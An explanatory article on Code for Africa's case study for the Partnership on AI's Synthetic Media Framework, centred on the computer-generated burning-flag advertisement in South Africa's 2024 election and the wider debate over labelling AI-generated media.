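# Code for Africa's case study for the Partnership on AI's Synthetic Media Framework

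## The Framework and how Code for Africa joined it, 2023–2024

In March 2025 the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit whose members come from industry, academia, civil society and the media, published a case study by Code for Africa, a civic technology nonprofit. The study is about a May 2024 South African election advertisement that showed a computer-generated national flag burning. According to PAI's summary, *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*, Code for Africa argues that the institutions that build, create and distribute AI-generated content, not audiences, should bear the burden of interpreting it. PAI concludes that a label from the advertisement's makers could have reduced the backlash.

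Code for Africa wrote the study as a supporter of PAI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a set of voluntary guidelines also known as the Synthetic Media Framework, or the Framework. The guidelines cover images, video and audio generated or altered by computer.

### How PAI drafted the Framework

Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and IBM founded PAI in 2016. PAI began working on AI-made media in 2019. Claire Leibowicz, its head of AI and media integrity, recalled in an interview for the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?* that policymakers were less interested in the topic then. They were an intended audience for the Framework but took no active part in developing it.

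The drafting ran from January 2022 to January 2023. A steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks. PAI also took public comments and held extra sessions with synthetic media start-ups and with a group of disinformation researchers. More than 50 organisations took part, among them social media platforms, newsrooms, universities and human rights groups, but PAI, in its questions and answers on the *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, calls itself the "primary arbiter" of the wording. The human rights organisation WITNESS brought some African experience to the draft. In *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (2023), WITNESS wrote that it had taken part from the start, drawing on workshops in sub-Saharan Africa, Brazil, Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

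PAI published the Framework on 27 February 2023 with ten launch supporters: Adobe, the BBC, the dating app Bumble, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, OpenAI, TikTok, WITNESS, and the start-ups D-ID, Respeecher and Synthesia. PAI told readers to think of the Framework as a constitution rather than a set of laws. Joining is voluntary, and PAI neither audits nor certifies supporters.

The Framework is voluntary, which is an obvious weakness. Leibowicz and Cardona (2024), both PAI staff, concede in *From Principles to Practices* that technology companies often promote voluntary governance to hold off regulation. Their defence is partly that no specific government rules could keep pace with the technology, and partly that PAI attached one firm condition to membership. PAI could not force supporters to follow the guidelines, but it required each to publish a case study explaining how it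 had applied them.

### What counts as synthetic media

*PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) defines synthetic media as visual, auditory or multimodal content that has been generated or modified, "commonly via artificial ...". The word "commonly" means that the definition can also cover images made with ordinary animation software. This matters for a case study of the flag advertisement because an advertising executive consulted by the South African news outlet Daily Maverick (2024) attributed the flames to standard animation tools rather than AI.

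Under the definition, such content is also often highly realistic, an average person would not recognise it as synthetic, and it may simulate objects, people or events. The Framework is mainly concerned with highly realistic material, but PAI adds in an appendix that what passes for realistic varies by region and with an audience's media literacy, and that cruder material can still do harm, as in the abuse of intimate images. Synthetic text is largely outside the Framework's scope.

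PAI does not treat any technique as harmful in itself. Depicting an event that never happened, or generating a whole scene, may serve satire, art or education as easily as fraud. A second appendix lists the harms that supporters should try to prevent. The entry on politics covers deceiving someone into voting for or against a candidate, damaging a candidate's reputation with false statements or acts, swaying an election by deception, and suppressing votes. Other entries cover disinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence, but none is specifically about public offence at a symbolic image.

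The guidance is based on consent, disclosure and transparency. Consent concerns the people whose likeness appears in the content. Disclosure means making it known that the content is synthetic. Transparency is broader and includes publishing a policy on synthetic media and being open about what the tools can do and where they fail.

### Direct and indirect disclosure

Direct disclosure is a notice that the viewer or listener can perceive, such as a label, a context note, a visible watermark or a spoken disclaimer. For example, the BBC used AI to replace the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous to protect their anonymity. Whenever one of them appeared on screen, the BBC disclosed in a caption that AI had modified the image.

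Indirect disclosure is embedded in the file, where software can read it. The best-known example is Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin and edits that follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe adds these records, combined with an invisible watermark, to the output of its image generator, Firefly. When someone uploads a Firefly image to a social network, the network's software can read the record and show users a label saying the image is synthetic, which turns the toolmaker's indirect disclosure into a direct one by the platform.

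However, the audience learns nothing if the toolmaker attaches no record or the platform does not look for one. Bumble wrote in its own case study that C2PA could solve its detection problems, but only with support from the whole industry. PAI also notes in the Framework that making disclosures stay with synthetic media is an open research problem.

PAI counts a written statement that fills a single frame of a video as indirect disclosure, presumably because hardly anyone watching at normal speed would notice it.

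### What PAI asks of each group

The Framework has twenty numbered practices. Some apply to everyone, and PAI divides the rest among three groups, which can overlap. Builders make the tools, Creators make the content, and Distributors publish or host it. Builders should give their users ways to disclose synthetic media, put indirect disclosure into their products as far as they can, and publish rules on acceptable use.

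Creators include film producers, hobbyists, influencers, activists and satirists, and anyone who commissions synthetic media or directs its making. A political party that orders a synthetic advertisement from a studio is therefore a Creator, and so is the studio. PAI asks Creators to explain how they obtained informed consent from the people they depict, with an exception for reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive purposes. It also asks them to disclose any use of synthesis, especially when not knowing about it "changes the way the content is perceived".

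Code for Africa's case depends mostly on that clause, which concerns what an audience would think if it did not know how the media was made, whatever software the maker used. But PAI lets Creators disclose directly, indirectly or both, depending on use and context, so a Creator could in principle comply with metadata that no voter would ever see. The text also does not settle how much alteration calls for a visible label. After the first round of case studies, Leibowicz and Cardona listed a clearer threshold for what is "synthetic enough" to need direct disclosure among the points that would inform later versions of the Framework.

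All Distributors should disclose synthetic content from third parties when they "confidently detect" it, and should publish a policy on synthetic media. How much they disclose therefore depends on how well they can detect it. PAI also distinguishes active Distributors, such as broadcasters and newspapers, which mostly carry their own material and make editorial decisions about it, from passive ones, such as social media platforms, which mostly host other people's uploads.

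An active Distributor should not air unattributed synthetic content. When it reports on harmful synthetic media that someone else made, it should add enough labelling and context that no reasonable viewer could mistake the material for real. If it finds it has unknowingly carried harmful synthetic content, it should correct the error promptly. PAI also asks it to make sure the people shown have consented to distribution, and to work towards recording the origin of all its media, including authentic footage.

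The duties of passive Distributors mainly concern harmful content. A platform should look for it using technical tools, user reports and staff, then label it, show it to fewer people or remove it. It should also tell users what kinds of synthetic media it permits. When a political video runs on television and then circulates online, both sets of Distributor duties apply, in addition to its Creator's.

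### The case studies

In the 2023 text, PAI asked each supporter for a case example or analysis every year. Each of the eighteen supporters published only one in total, and these came out over three rounds.

The first round of case studies came out in March 2024. The ten launch supporters each contributed one, mostly about their own products or editorial decisions. The themes were consent, transparency and the line between harmful and responsible uses. PAI added an eleventh, *How the risk of synthetic media that affects global election information is growing* (2024), whose examples included a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden gave American voters false information about voting. PAI had not made or hosted the material it discussed, and WITNESS wrote about other people's artistic projects, so there were already precedents for a study by an outsider when Code for Africa wrote its own.

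For the second round of case studies, the Partnership on AI narrowed the subject to direct disclosure, which it considered underexplored. It released five studies on 19 November 2024, by Meta, Microsoft, the image-authentication company Truepic, the child safety nonprofit Thorn, and researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The last three, released in March 2025, came from Google, Code for Africa and Meedan, a nonprofit that builds software for fact-checkers.

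PAI gave first-round contributors a template, published as *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study* (2024), and later wrote a separate one for Google, Meta and Microsoft. The original has eight headings, which run from the organisation's background, challenge and objective, through its application of the Framework, to obstacles, benefits, lessons and a space for anything else. Under most headings, PAI marks some questions as required and others as suggested. Contributors must describe the potential for harm and say whether it matches an entry in the Framework's list of harms. If it does not, they must say whether PAI should add it. They must also name their disclosure methods, explain what it means for those methods to work well, and say whether they can measure this.

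These questions suit a company that labels content, since it may have data on how its users respond, but they suit an outside analyst less well. The template does allow for outside analysts, because an organisation may describe its role in the case as "neither" rather than as developer, creator or distributor. But a group that writes about somebody else's unlabelled video has no label whose effect it could measure, and can only reason about what a label might have done.

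The template also left authors a good deal of freedom. Some wrote about a single hard decision and others about company policy in general, and Leibowicz and Cardona report that PAI pressed all of them for more detail. They liken the collection to case law. The comparison is somewhat generous, since a court hears more than one side and rules on the facts, while each study is one organisation's account. Leibowicz and Cardona hope that civil society groups will use the material to hold institutions to account, and that such groups will be able to press companies for specifics in future.

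### Code for Africa

On its *About Us* page, Code for Africa describes itself as the continent's largest network of civic technology and data journalism labs, with 115 staff and teams in more than 22 countries. It is a registered nonprofit in South Africa and Kenya. Its projects include PesaCheck, which does fact-checking, and CivicSignal, a research programme that uses machine learning and large datasets to study Africa's media. It also manages a network of investigative newsrooms and trains digital journalists. Code for Africa, which later analysed a party's campaign advertisement, states that it neither supports nor opposes any political party or candidate. It lists Meta, another supporter of the Framework, as a partner.

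Code for Africa became a PAI partner on 12 February 2021, before the Framework existed, together with Adobe, Meedan, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre. All five joined PAI's programme on AI and media integrity, whose members PAI later consulted in three meetings while drafting the Framework. The Partnership on AI (2021) said that Code for Africa was alert to the unintended consequences of applying Western information strategies in the global south, and would help PAI communicate its work to African audiences. Justin Arenstein, Code for Africa's chief executive, said that many decisions affecting Africans rest on data and algorithms with no relevance to African reality.

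Code for Africa joined the Framework in September 2023. Truepic (2023) announced its entry on 26 September and named Code for Africa, Meedan, Thorn and the Stanford institute as the other new supporters. After Meta and Microsoft joined in June and Google in July, these five brought the number of supporters to eighteen.

Most of the new group were not companies with a synthetic media product or a platform to govern, as PAI had intended. *PAI Welcomes Diverse Cohort of Partners to Synthetic Media Framework* quotes Leibowicz as saying that work on disclosure needed civil society, academic and start-up perspectives if it was to respect people's rights. PAI also argued that recommendations to Builders, Creators and Distributors have to fit the norms of the society in which people use them, and that civil society organisations understand those norms best. Elsewhere, PAI acknowledges that these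 organisations do not typically build, make or distribute synthetic media, but says they should be central to developing and applying the rules for it.

Code for Africa therefore had to write a case study for PAI, although it had no synthetic media product of its own to write about. Eight months after joining, it found a subject in the South African election campaign.

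## The burning-flag advertisement and Code for Africa's argument, May 2024 to March 2025

South Africa held national and provincial elections on 29 May 2024. Analysts expected the African National Congress (ANC), in power since the end of apartheid in 1994, to lose its parliamentary majority and need coalition partners. The Democratic Alliance (DA), then the largest opposition party, campaigned against what it called the "doomsday coalition", a possible alliance of the ANC, the left-wing Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF) and the uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) Party of former president Jacob Zuma.

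### The advertisement

The DA released the advertisement, its fourth of the campaign, in Johannesburg on Sunday 5 May. It lasts 32 seconds, according to the news site explain.co.za, and shows the national flag burning to embers while a narrator speaks. The narrator says that the ANC will lose its majority for the first time in 30 years and will do anything to stay in power. The narrator then asks viewers to imagine the ANC governing with "the violent EFF" and "the Zuma faction", and says that life will only get worse under this coalition. After the narrator says that the election is about survival, the video plays in reverse, according to ABC News' *A campaign ad by a South African party showing a burning flag*, and the flag emerges intact. The advertisement ends with a call, spoken and on screen, to unite to rescue South Africa and vote DA.

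In *The DA flag ad*, Haffajee asked Ashor Sarupen, a deputy chairperson of the DA's federal council, about the advertisement. Sarupen said that the flag stood for the constitution and the country's institutions, and that it burns at the mention of the coalition because those parties would destroy both. He said that the restored flag meant voters could still prevent this, and that the party was aiming at undecided voters.

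Dentlinger (2024), in *DA stands by burning flag ad*, reported that the advertisement had more than three million online views in 36 hours. By 9 May the DA's leader, John Steenhuisen, was claiming over four million, and said that "millions more" people had seen or heard it on television and radio stations not run by the public broadcaster. In a later ruling, the communications regulator's complaints committee said only that the advertisement ran on various other platforms, including social media.

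### The reactions

President Cyril Ramaphosa, who leads the ANC, called the advertisement "despicable" and "treasonous". The Presidency's written statement of 7 May, *President condemns undermining of the national flag for party political gain*, was milder. It did not mention treason and affirmed the right to free expression, but it called the depiction "inciteful" and condemned the use of a unifying symbol for party purposes.

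Newspapers most often quoted the criticism from Thuli Madonsela, a former public protector (the state's ombudsman). She said in TimesLIVE's *The alternative to being rescued is dying* (2024) that she understood the intention, but that the party should have found another metaphor because many people see the flag as a symbol of triumph over apartheid. She also wondered, in SowetanLIVE's *DA's burning of SA flag a disgrace* (2024), whether the designer had an unconscious rage against the flag. Mmusi Maimane, a former DA leader who by then led a rival party, called the advertisement embarrassing and divisive. The South African Human Rights Commission, quoted in IOL's *Human Rights Commission condemns burning of SA flag in DA advert* (2024), warned that the advertisement threatened social peace.

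The talk of treason had little legal basis, since burning the flag is not a crime in South Africa. Zizi Kodwa, the minister responsible for national symbols, seems to have recognised that the law did not ban it. He was taking legal advice and had urged the electoral commission to consider adding a ban on desecrating national symbols to the parties' code of conduct (Chetty, 2024, *Zizi Kodwa mulls legal action over DA advert*). Kgosi Maepa, a former ANC chair in the city of Tshwane, nevertheless opened a police case against Steenhuisen for treason and *crimen injuria*, the offence of seriously violating another person's dignity. A political analyst quoted in The Citizen's *DA burning SA flag in ad on social media not illegal* called the case nonsense.

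The DA did not apologise. Steenhuisen had presented the video at its launch as "a symbolic representation of the future" under the coalition, and Helen Zille, the party's federal chairperson, called the fire figurative. A DA councillor said she would have expected more outrage about children dying in pit toilets. Sarupen dismissed the backlash, saying that it was confined to X and that X was full of bots. Solly Moeng, a political analyst outside the party, also defended the video, telling the public broadcaster that the country was in turmoil and that there was nothing wrong with portraying it that way.

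### The public broadcaster's refusal

The South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC), the public broadcaster, refused to carry the advertisement. The DA complained to the Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA), where a complaints committee chaired by Judge Thokozile Masipa heard the case. According to the judgment, *Democratic Alliance v South African Broadcasting Corporation* (Masipa, 2024), the SABC had written to the party on 26 April asking it to remove the burning flag. If that date is right, the SABC objected more than a week before the public launch, although elsewhere the judgment describes the refusal as following a public outcry. The DA changed "will lose" to "is set to lose" in the narration but kept the burning flag.

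On 9 May the SABC set out its reasons in *Rejection of Democratic Alliance's TV Advertisement* (2024), a letter to the regulator. The letter's eight points concern the dignity of the flag, the public outcry, the president's condemnation, the broadcaster's duty to promote nation building, and a separate complaint about some of the words used. None concerns how the DA made the images or whether viewers might take them for real.

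The committee found against the SABC on 22 May. Under South African law a broadcaster need not carry political advertisements, but once it carries them for one party it must offer the others a similar opportunity. It may then reject an advertisement only for poor technical quality or for content that breaks the law or encourages others to break it. Public anger and the president's displeasure were not valid grounds. On 24 May, five days before the vote, ICASA approved the committee's recommendations, fining the SABC R500,000 and ordering it to air the advertisement, as TechCentral reported. The SABC said it was studying the ruling and would take advice, and it is unclear whether it ever broadcast the video.

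### How the flag sequence was made

The Partnership on AI has described the making of the video in three ways. In the blog post announcing the case study, it wrote that the party had used generative AI tools and that the video was "AI-generated". Its index of the later case studies, *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, has "AI-manipulated" in the study's title and "computer generated" in the text beneath. "AI-manipulated" suggests that someone altered existing footage, and "AI-generated" suggests that a model produced the pictures from scratch, while "computer generated" would be true of any digital animation.

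Only the broadest of the three is well supported by sources from the time. According to Masipa's judgment, the advertisement "digitally depicts" the burning through a computer-generated image. The DA's marketing director had given the committee an affidavit, so this description may well have come from the party. Chetty wrote of a "digital version" of the flag. In *No need to flag the DA*, the columnist Saunderson-Meyer described a computer-generated paper flag lying on what looked like a grill.

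The limited evidence on AI in particular suggests that it was not used. William Bird and Thandi Smith of Media Monitoring Africa, a watchdog that had written AI guidelines for political parties, discussed the advertisement in Daily Maverick's *As the elections draw near, it's time to ask political parties* (2024), after people asked them whether the fire was AI-generated and whether the DA should have declared it. An advertising executive, who attributed the fire to ordinary animation tools, told them that AI would have done a considerably better job. However, the executive had apparently only watched the video and had no stated part in making it. When the DA's leaders defended the advertisement, they discussed the meaning of the flag and did not mention the software.

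The use of generative AI is therefore unconfirmed, and PAI gives no source for it in either summary. The case falls under the Framework either way, but a "Made with AI" label might have been false, while "computer-generated image" would have been true on any of these accounts.

### What Code for Africa recommended

Code for Africa's study came out ten months after the election. PAI attributes four recommendations to the study in its summary, along with the principle that institutions should bear the burden of interpretation.

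The first recommendation is full disclosure of all AI-generated or AI-edited content. In the Framework's terms, this falls mainly on Creators, here the DA and whoever animated the flag for it. Distributors would have to label what Creators had not, and the recommendation would depend on Builders to supply tools that make disclosure easy. It is stricter than the Framework, which stresses disclosure when knowing that content is synthetic would change how people perceive it. Code for Africa apparently wants disclosure every time, which would avoid arguments about whether viewers were likely to be fooled. But PAI's summary words the recommendation in terms of AI, so if the executive was right about the animation tools, it would not have covered the advertisement that prompted it.

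The other three recommendations are that newsrooms train their staff to use generative AI tools, revise their journalistic policies to reflect advances in AI, and be more open with their users about editorial policies and standards. All three address newsrooms as active Distributors, and the training would also help them as Creators when they produce synthetic material.

Advice to journalists can help even when the advertisement comes from a party, because journalists carried the story to people who had not seen the video. Some, like Chetty, made the video's origin clear, but the ABC News report, which came from the Associated Press, describes a video showing the flag in flames and quotes critics of burning it without mentioning that the flag was computer-generated. SowetanLIVE's headline called the DA's "burning of SA flag" a disgrace. A newsroom that had trained its staff to describe synthetic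 images would probably have added a few words to clarify this in both places, and such training does not need the party's cooperation.

Broadcasters that carried the advertisement itself had less freedom. South African regulations forbid them to edit a political advertisement, so only the DA could have put a label in it. Broadcasters must follow each political advertisement with a standard recorded message identifying it as such, but the rules that Masipa cites do not require that message to mention synthetic images. A missing AI label is also not one of the two grounds for rejection. A broadcaster that had followed the Framework and rejected the advertisement only because the flag was unlabelled would probably have lost before the regulator, as the SABC did.

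The principle about the burden of interpretation applies to Builders, Creators and Distributors. It is easiest to defend for content that audiences cannot check, such as a cloned voice. It is harder to defend for the burning flag. People who know exactly how an image was made can still disagree about what it means and whether a party should use it, so no institution could have settled those questions for South African voters.

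### Whether a label would have helped

PAI's claims about disclosure vary in strength. In its blog post, PAI says that direct disclosure by the video's creator "could have mitigated some of the public backlash", but also that a lack of disclosure led to the outrage. In the index, it attributes the backlash to the burning flag itself, then suggests that disclosure could have ensured that the public paid attention to the DA's political message instead. The cause of the backlash matters because a label can correct a false belief about how an image was made but cannot make the image less offensive.

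Some viewers may have believed that the DA had set fire to a real flag. Others will have known it was animated, or not cared, and objected to seeing the flag in flames at all. A label could have helped the first group but would not have addressed the second group's objection.

Several critics explicitly placed themselves in the second group. Sechaba Zaza Mamoepa, an advocate quoted by TimesLIVE, objected to burning the flag "or depicting an image" of it burning. Madonsela said that "we protect its versions wherever we are", and her remark about other metaphors shows she had read the fire as a metaphor. In The Citizen's *DA's flag advert is up in flames*, the former premier Tokyo Sexwale condemned anyone who burns the flag "physically or on social media", and the criminologist Witness Maluleka said the practice should be discouraged even though the party "didn't burn a real flag". Haffajee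 called the advertisement an allegory but still found it contrived and ill-considered.

The formal complaints are similar. Maepa complained that the video hurt people who had lived through apartheid. In *Bertha Kgokong v SABC SAFM* (Masipa, 2024), Kgokong, a listener, complained that an SABC talk station had given the DA too much exposure by discussing the advertisement all day. Kgokong's allegation that the station had misled its audience concerned whether the discussion was news or party promotion. The committee dismissed the complaint, noting the SABC's uncontradicted evidence that most callers had sharply criticised the advertisement.

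A third case before the committee came from Media Monitoring Africa and two other groups, which wanted the advertisement aired. They argued, according to Campaign for Free Expression's *MMA, CFE and SOS have laid a Complaint with the ICASA's CCC* (2024), that the SABC had no power to ban an advertisement for being controversial. The committee dismissed that complaint too, ruling in *Media Monitoring Africa v South African Broadcasting Corporation* (Masipa, 2024) that only a party or candidate may contest such a refusal. Media Monitoring Africa's guidelines ask parties to disclose their use of AI, but its complaint to the regulator was about censorship.

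This evidence is limited because the people quoted are mostly politicians, lawyers and commentators, and Masipa mentions other complaints that fell outside the committee's jurisdiction. Also, anyone who thought the fire was real would not have known to complain of deception. They would have accused the DA of burning the flag, as many people did. Ramaphosa said that the party had gone to "burn this symbol of our unity", and the Human Rights Commission condemned "the burning of the national flag". Both phrases could reflect a mistaken belief that a real flag was burned, but they could also be loose descriptions of a video, and the Presidency's own statement calls it a depiction.

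The best case for PAI's claim starts with the viewers whose reactions nobody recorded. Millions of people saw the video within days, many presumably on small screens and without the speeches in which DA leaders explained it. Newspapers also ran still images of the flag in flames, which left out its restoration at the end of the video. Words such as "computer-generated image, no flag was burned", printed across the picture from the first second, would have stayed in those stills and made it harder for opponents to say that the DA had burned the flag. Some people do see a real difference between destroying a national symbol and drawing its destruction. The party would also have lost very little by adding the label, since its leaders were already insisting that the fire was symbolic.

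Even so, the effect was probably small. The critics who addressed the point said that it made no difference to them, and people were angry even though the DA had explained at the launch that the image was symbolic. A trial in which some South Africans saw the advertisement with a label and others saw it without one would be much better evidence than these quotations, but PAI cites none. The label's wording would matter too. A bare notice that AI was involved, the sort that Google questioned in its own case study, would not have made clear whether a flag had burned.

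The suggestion that a label would have kept attention on the DA's message is even weaker, because it assumes that the flag distracted from a message the party had built around it. Steenhuisen told supporters that the coalition would burn the constitution, the currency and property rights to ashes just as it would burn the flag. The party also did not seem to think the uproar had hurt it. Steenhuisen called the video the most successful political advertisement in the country's democratic history and said that the SABC's ban had only reinforced its message.

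PAI concedes that Code for Africa's recommendations could not have prevented the video's creation or spread. The DA was not a supporter of the Framework, the advertisement was lawful, and the party had kept the burning flag even when the SABC made removing it a condition of airing the advertisement. The party might have accepted a label, since it could have kept the image.

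## How the case study series was used and received, 2025–2026

Code for Africa called for disclosing all AI-generated and AI-edited content. Meta and Google had already labelled such content for very large audiences, and their case studies give reasons for labelling more selectively.

### What Meta and Google learned about labels

In May 2024, the month of the flag advertisement, Meta began labelling synthetic content across its platforms "Made with AI". Its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, had recommended labelling misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* describes the case that led to this recommendation. A Facebook user had posted a video of President Biden that looped one moment to suggest inappropriate behaviour, and the Board agreed that it did not break Meta's rules on manipulated media because nobody had used AI to alter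 it. Any disclosure rule that mentions only AI would also miss misleading edits made without it.

Meta's label soon appeared on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many creators, according to the Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. After a backlash, Meta announced that it would change the label to "AI info", as PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) reported on 1 July. The new wording is accurate for both generated and edited content, but vaguer.

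Full disclosure also assumes that creators know when they have used AI. In the Partnership on AI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content*, a preview of the second-round studies, one platform reported that many creators did not know they had made an edit that would trigger a label. One organisation found that most AI-edited content on a platform had only cosmetic or artistic changes, so labelling everything would mostly mean labelling such edits, and platforms would have to detect many of them without the creator's help. Even so, Code for Africa was not alone in preferring too many labels to too few, as some platforms were willing to over-label in 2024 because of the number of elections that year.

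Google based its case study on user research it had done to design disclosures for YouTube, Search and Google Ads. It recommends a prominent label when deceptive content could do serious harm. But according to the Partnership on AI, Google also found that a label saying only whether content is AI-generated can make it harder for people to judge whether the content is trustworthy. Many people take such a label to mean "true" or "false", although a synthetic image can illustrate a true story and a real photograph can have a false caption. Google therefore also wants users to see information such as where an image came from, how old it is and where else it has appeared.

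Google also had to consider two side effects when deciding how prominent to make its labels. The first is the implied authenticity effect, in which people may assume that unlabeled content is real because other content carries AI labels. The second is the liar's dividend, the advantage someone gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake because people know that fakes are common.

Two later papers provide evidence on implied authenticity. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed people in Germany Instagram-style posts, some with labels. Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of AI-generated images by about 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labelled posts also made unlabelled images seem slightly more authentic, an increase about a fifth the size of that reduction. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar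 effect from two survey experiments in which 11,044 participants judged political news posts. Labels also lowered participants' belief in the posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

People could safely assume that unlabelled images were real only if every synthetic image had a label, and a voluntary system will always miss some. The more people rely on labels, the more readily they will believe an unlabelled fake. The German result suggests that this harm is small compared with the direct benefit of labelling. A bigger obstacle may be that labels also make people less likely to believe true claims, so a party that honestly labels its advertisement could lose credibility to a rival that does not.

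### Harms that labels do not prevent

Like Code for Africa, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI had no synthetic media product to write about, so its researchers Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt analysed other people's conduct in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2024). They discuss three American cases: schoolchildren who made fake nude images of classmates, a man accused of sending generated images to a 15-year-old boy, and a man who altered photographs of real children, perhaps only for himself. Only the man who sent images to the boy appears to have disclosed that he had used AI, and this did not protect the boy.

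They argue that the harm of this material lies in its creation and existence, whatever viewers believe about its origin. Prevention therefore has to come earlier, when Builders choose training data and develop models. Labels can still help investigators, who would otherwise waste time looking for a child who does not exist. But an offender could also falsely label a real photograph as AI-generated so that the police give it less priority.

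Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt think disclosure can do more against election disinformation if Builders put it into their tools so that bad actors cannot avoid it. This requires more than asking a political party to add a caption. The same distinction between a false belief about an image and offence at the image itself applies to the burning flag, although the harms differ greatly.

Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt are less worried than many about the liar's dividend, at least in court. Defendants who claimed that real abuse images were computer-generated routinely failed, because prosecutors could prove the images were real, though people had feared since the days of Photoshop that this defence would succeed. The two expect courts to keep demanding evidence for such claims, even though generated images are now far more realistic. Politicians face no such test if they call a genuine recording fake a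 few days before a vote.

Meedan's case concerns content that platforms may never see. Meedan worked with three regional organisations to study harmful content about gender in South Asia. It used Check, its tool that lets users of closed messaging apps such as WhatsApp report suspicious material. Meedan describes what seems to be the same project as an analysis of 450 social media posts with partners from India and Pakistan. The partners found that some of the content had synthetic components. Meedan asked platforms to improve their monitoring, give researchers more access to data, and set up local channels for community organisations to escalate urgent cases.

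The Partnership on AI adds that direct disclosure could have helped the researchers identify synthetic content sooner. This is true but not very useful, because people who make such content to harm women have little reason to label it. Meedan's own proposals would work without those people's cooperation. Code for Africa also wants institutions to do more, but its first recommendation depends on Creators being willing to disclose.

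### "Material" uses of AI

PAI responded to over-labelling by asking which uses of AI matter. Leibowicz had raised the question in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, published in Tech Policy Press. Policymakers such as the US Federal Communications Commission had said that voters "deserve to know" whether the voices and images in political commercials are authentic. She replied that policymakers first had to consider what audiences deserve to know, and who should tell them.

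The Partnership on AI's *Towards Responsible AI Content*, published with the second round in November 2024, calls a use of AI "material" if it affects the meaning of the content enough to warrant specific and prominent disclosure. It lists three typical material uses: content about elections and current events, photorealistic content, and changes that show someone doing or saying something they did not. Colour correction, noise removal and photographers' usual aesthetic edits are typically immaterial. PAI accepts that a complete definition is probably impossible, because the same edit can be trivial in one context and important in another, as when a colour correction changes a politician's skin colour.

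Election content is on PAI's material list because user research in the case studies suggested that people want to know when it involves AI. PAI and Code for Africa therefore agree more on campaign material than on content in general. Both would want a label on a generated scene or a cloned voice in a party's advertisement. They differ most clearly on everyday content, where Code for Africa would apparently label a holiday photograph sharpened with AI and PAI would not. A sharpened photograph of a candidate is harder to classify because the subject is on PAI's material list and the edit is on its immaterial list.

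PAI recommends indirect disclosure for all media, including media made without AI, so that audiences can look up a file's history and decide for themselves what is material. In its example, a user who can see that an image of a fire at a town hall was made with an AI tool knows that it is safe to go to an event there. Learning that the burning flag was animated would also settle a question of fact, but it would have much less bearing on what the viewer does next.

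The two companies' advertising rules now resemble these two approaches. Google's *AI Transparency in ads* requires election advertisers to disclose synthetic or digitally altered content that is "consequential to the claims made in the ad". This wording covers ordinary animation as well as AI, but the DA could have argued that a symbolic fire was not consequential to its claims about a coalition. Meta requires political advertisers to disclose images, video or audio created or edited with AI, which is closer to Code for Africa's position. For other advertisements, Meta omits the label when its own AI tools have made only minor changes, such as resizing.

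Platforms have different rules on disclosure and labelling. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) identifies 18 social media platforms with such policies. Some require disclosure only under certain conditions. Four, including LinkedIn and X, do not require it from users but label AI-generated content they detect themselves.

### The June 2025 recommendations

After the last three studies, PAI drew conclusions from the whole series in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025). Its recommendations fall under seven themes: staff and research to keep policies up to date, labels with context, media literacy, priority for high-risk content, published policies on synthetic media, information about the origin of all media, and consent.

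Four of these themes are close to Code for Africa's concerns. On labels, Leibowicz and Cardona recommend layered systems, such as Content Credentials, that show who made the content, where it came from and which model generated it. They also recommend that every platform use the same symbol to open this information. Such a system is more demanding than a simple AI label, but it would probably have suited the flag advertisement better because it could have shown that the image was an animation commissioned by a party.

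The Partnership on AI (PAI) says media organisations should publish policies that tell users when they do and do not use synthetic media tools. For organisations in general, it recommends specific examples, regular compliance reports, a way to appeal, internal audits and possibly outside verification for high-stakes uses. Code for Africa also wanted newsrooms to revise their policies and be more open about them. PAI's recommendations add ways to check whether an organisation follows its own policy, which the Framework lacks.

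The two authors want sustained funding for media literacy campaigns, with civil society groups that know the region adapting the material to local languages, media habits and technology. They also want special programmes for young and elderly people. PAI says all the case studies underscored that disclosure fails if users do not understand it. This is the only finding in the synthesis that PAI attributes to every contributor, including Code for Africa.

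The strongest recommendation is that policymakers around the world "must consider" regulating synthetic media in elections through strict disclosure requirements, along with ways to debunk false content during the silent periods before a vote, when campaigning stops. Companies should also set up dedicated response teams for election content. This is a notable step towards legal rules for an organisation whose own guidance is voluntary, although "must consider" leaves governments free to decide against them.

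PAI warns that the themes and recommendations are its own and come from a "limited sample" of contributors. The recommendations mention examples from Google, Adobe and WITNESS but none from Code for Africa, so their overlap with Code for Africa's study does not show that the study influenced them. Leibowicz and Cardona ask the industry to set thresholds for material and immaterial edits, so the main question from November 2024 was still open.

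### The Framework and the EU code

In March 2025 PAI promised to incorporate the lessons into the Framework "in the coming months". It is unclear whether PAI ever revised the text. The clearest sign that the series was used is in PAI's later work on European policy.

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose it. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) explains that the Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Even if South Africa had had such a law, it might not have covered the burning flag, because it is unclear whether AI was used and whether the flag would falsely appear authentic. The paper traces many of the hardest labelling decisions to thresholds of this kind.

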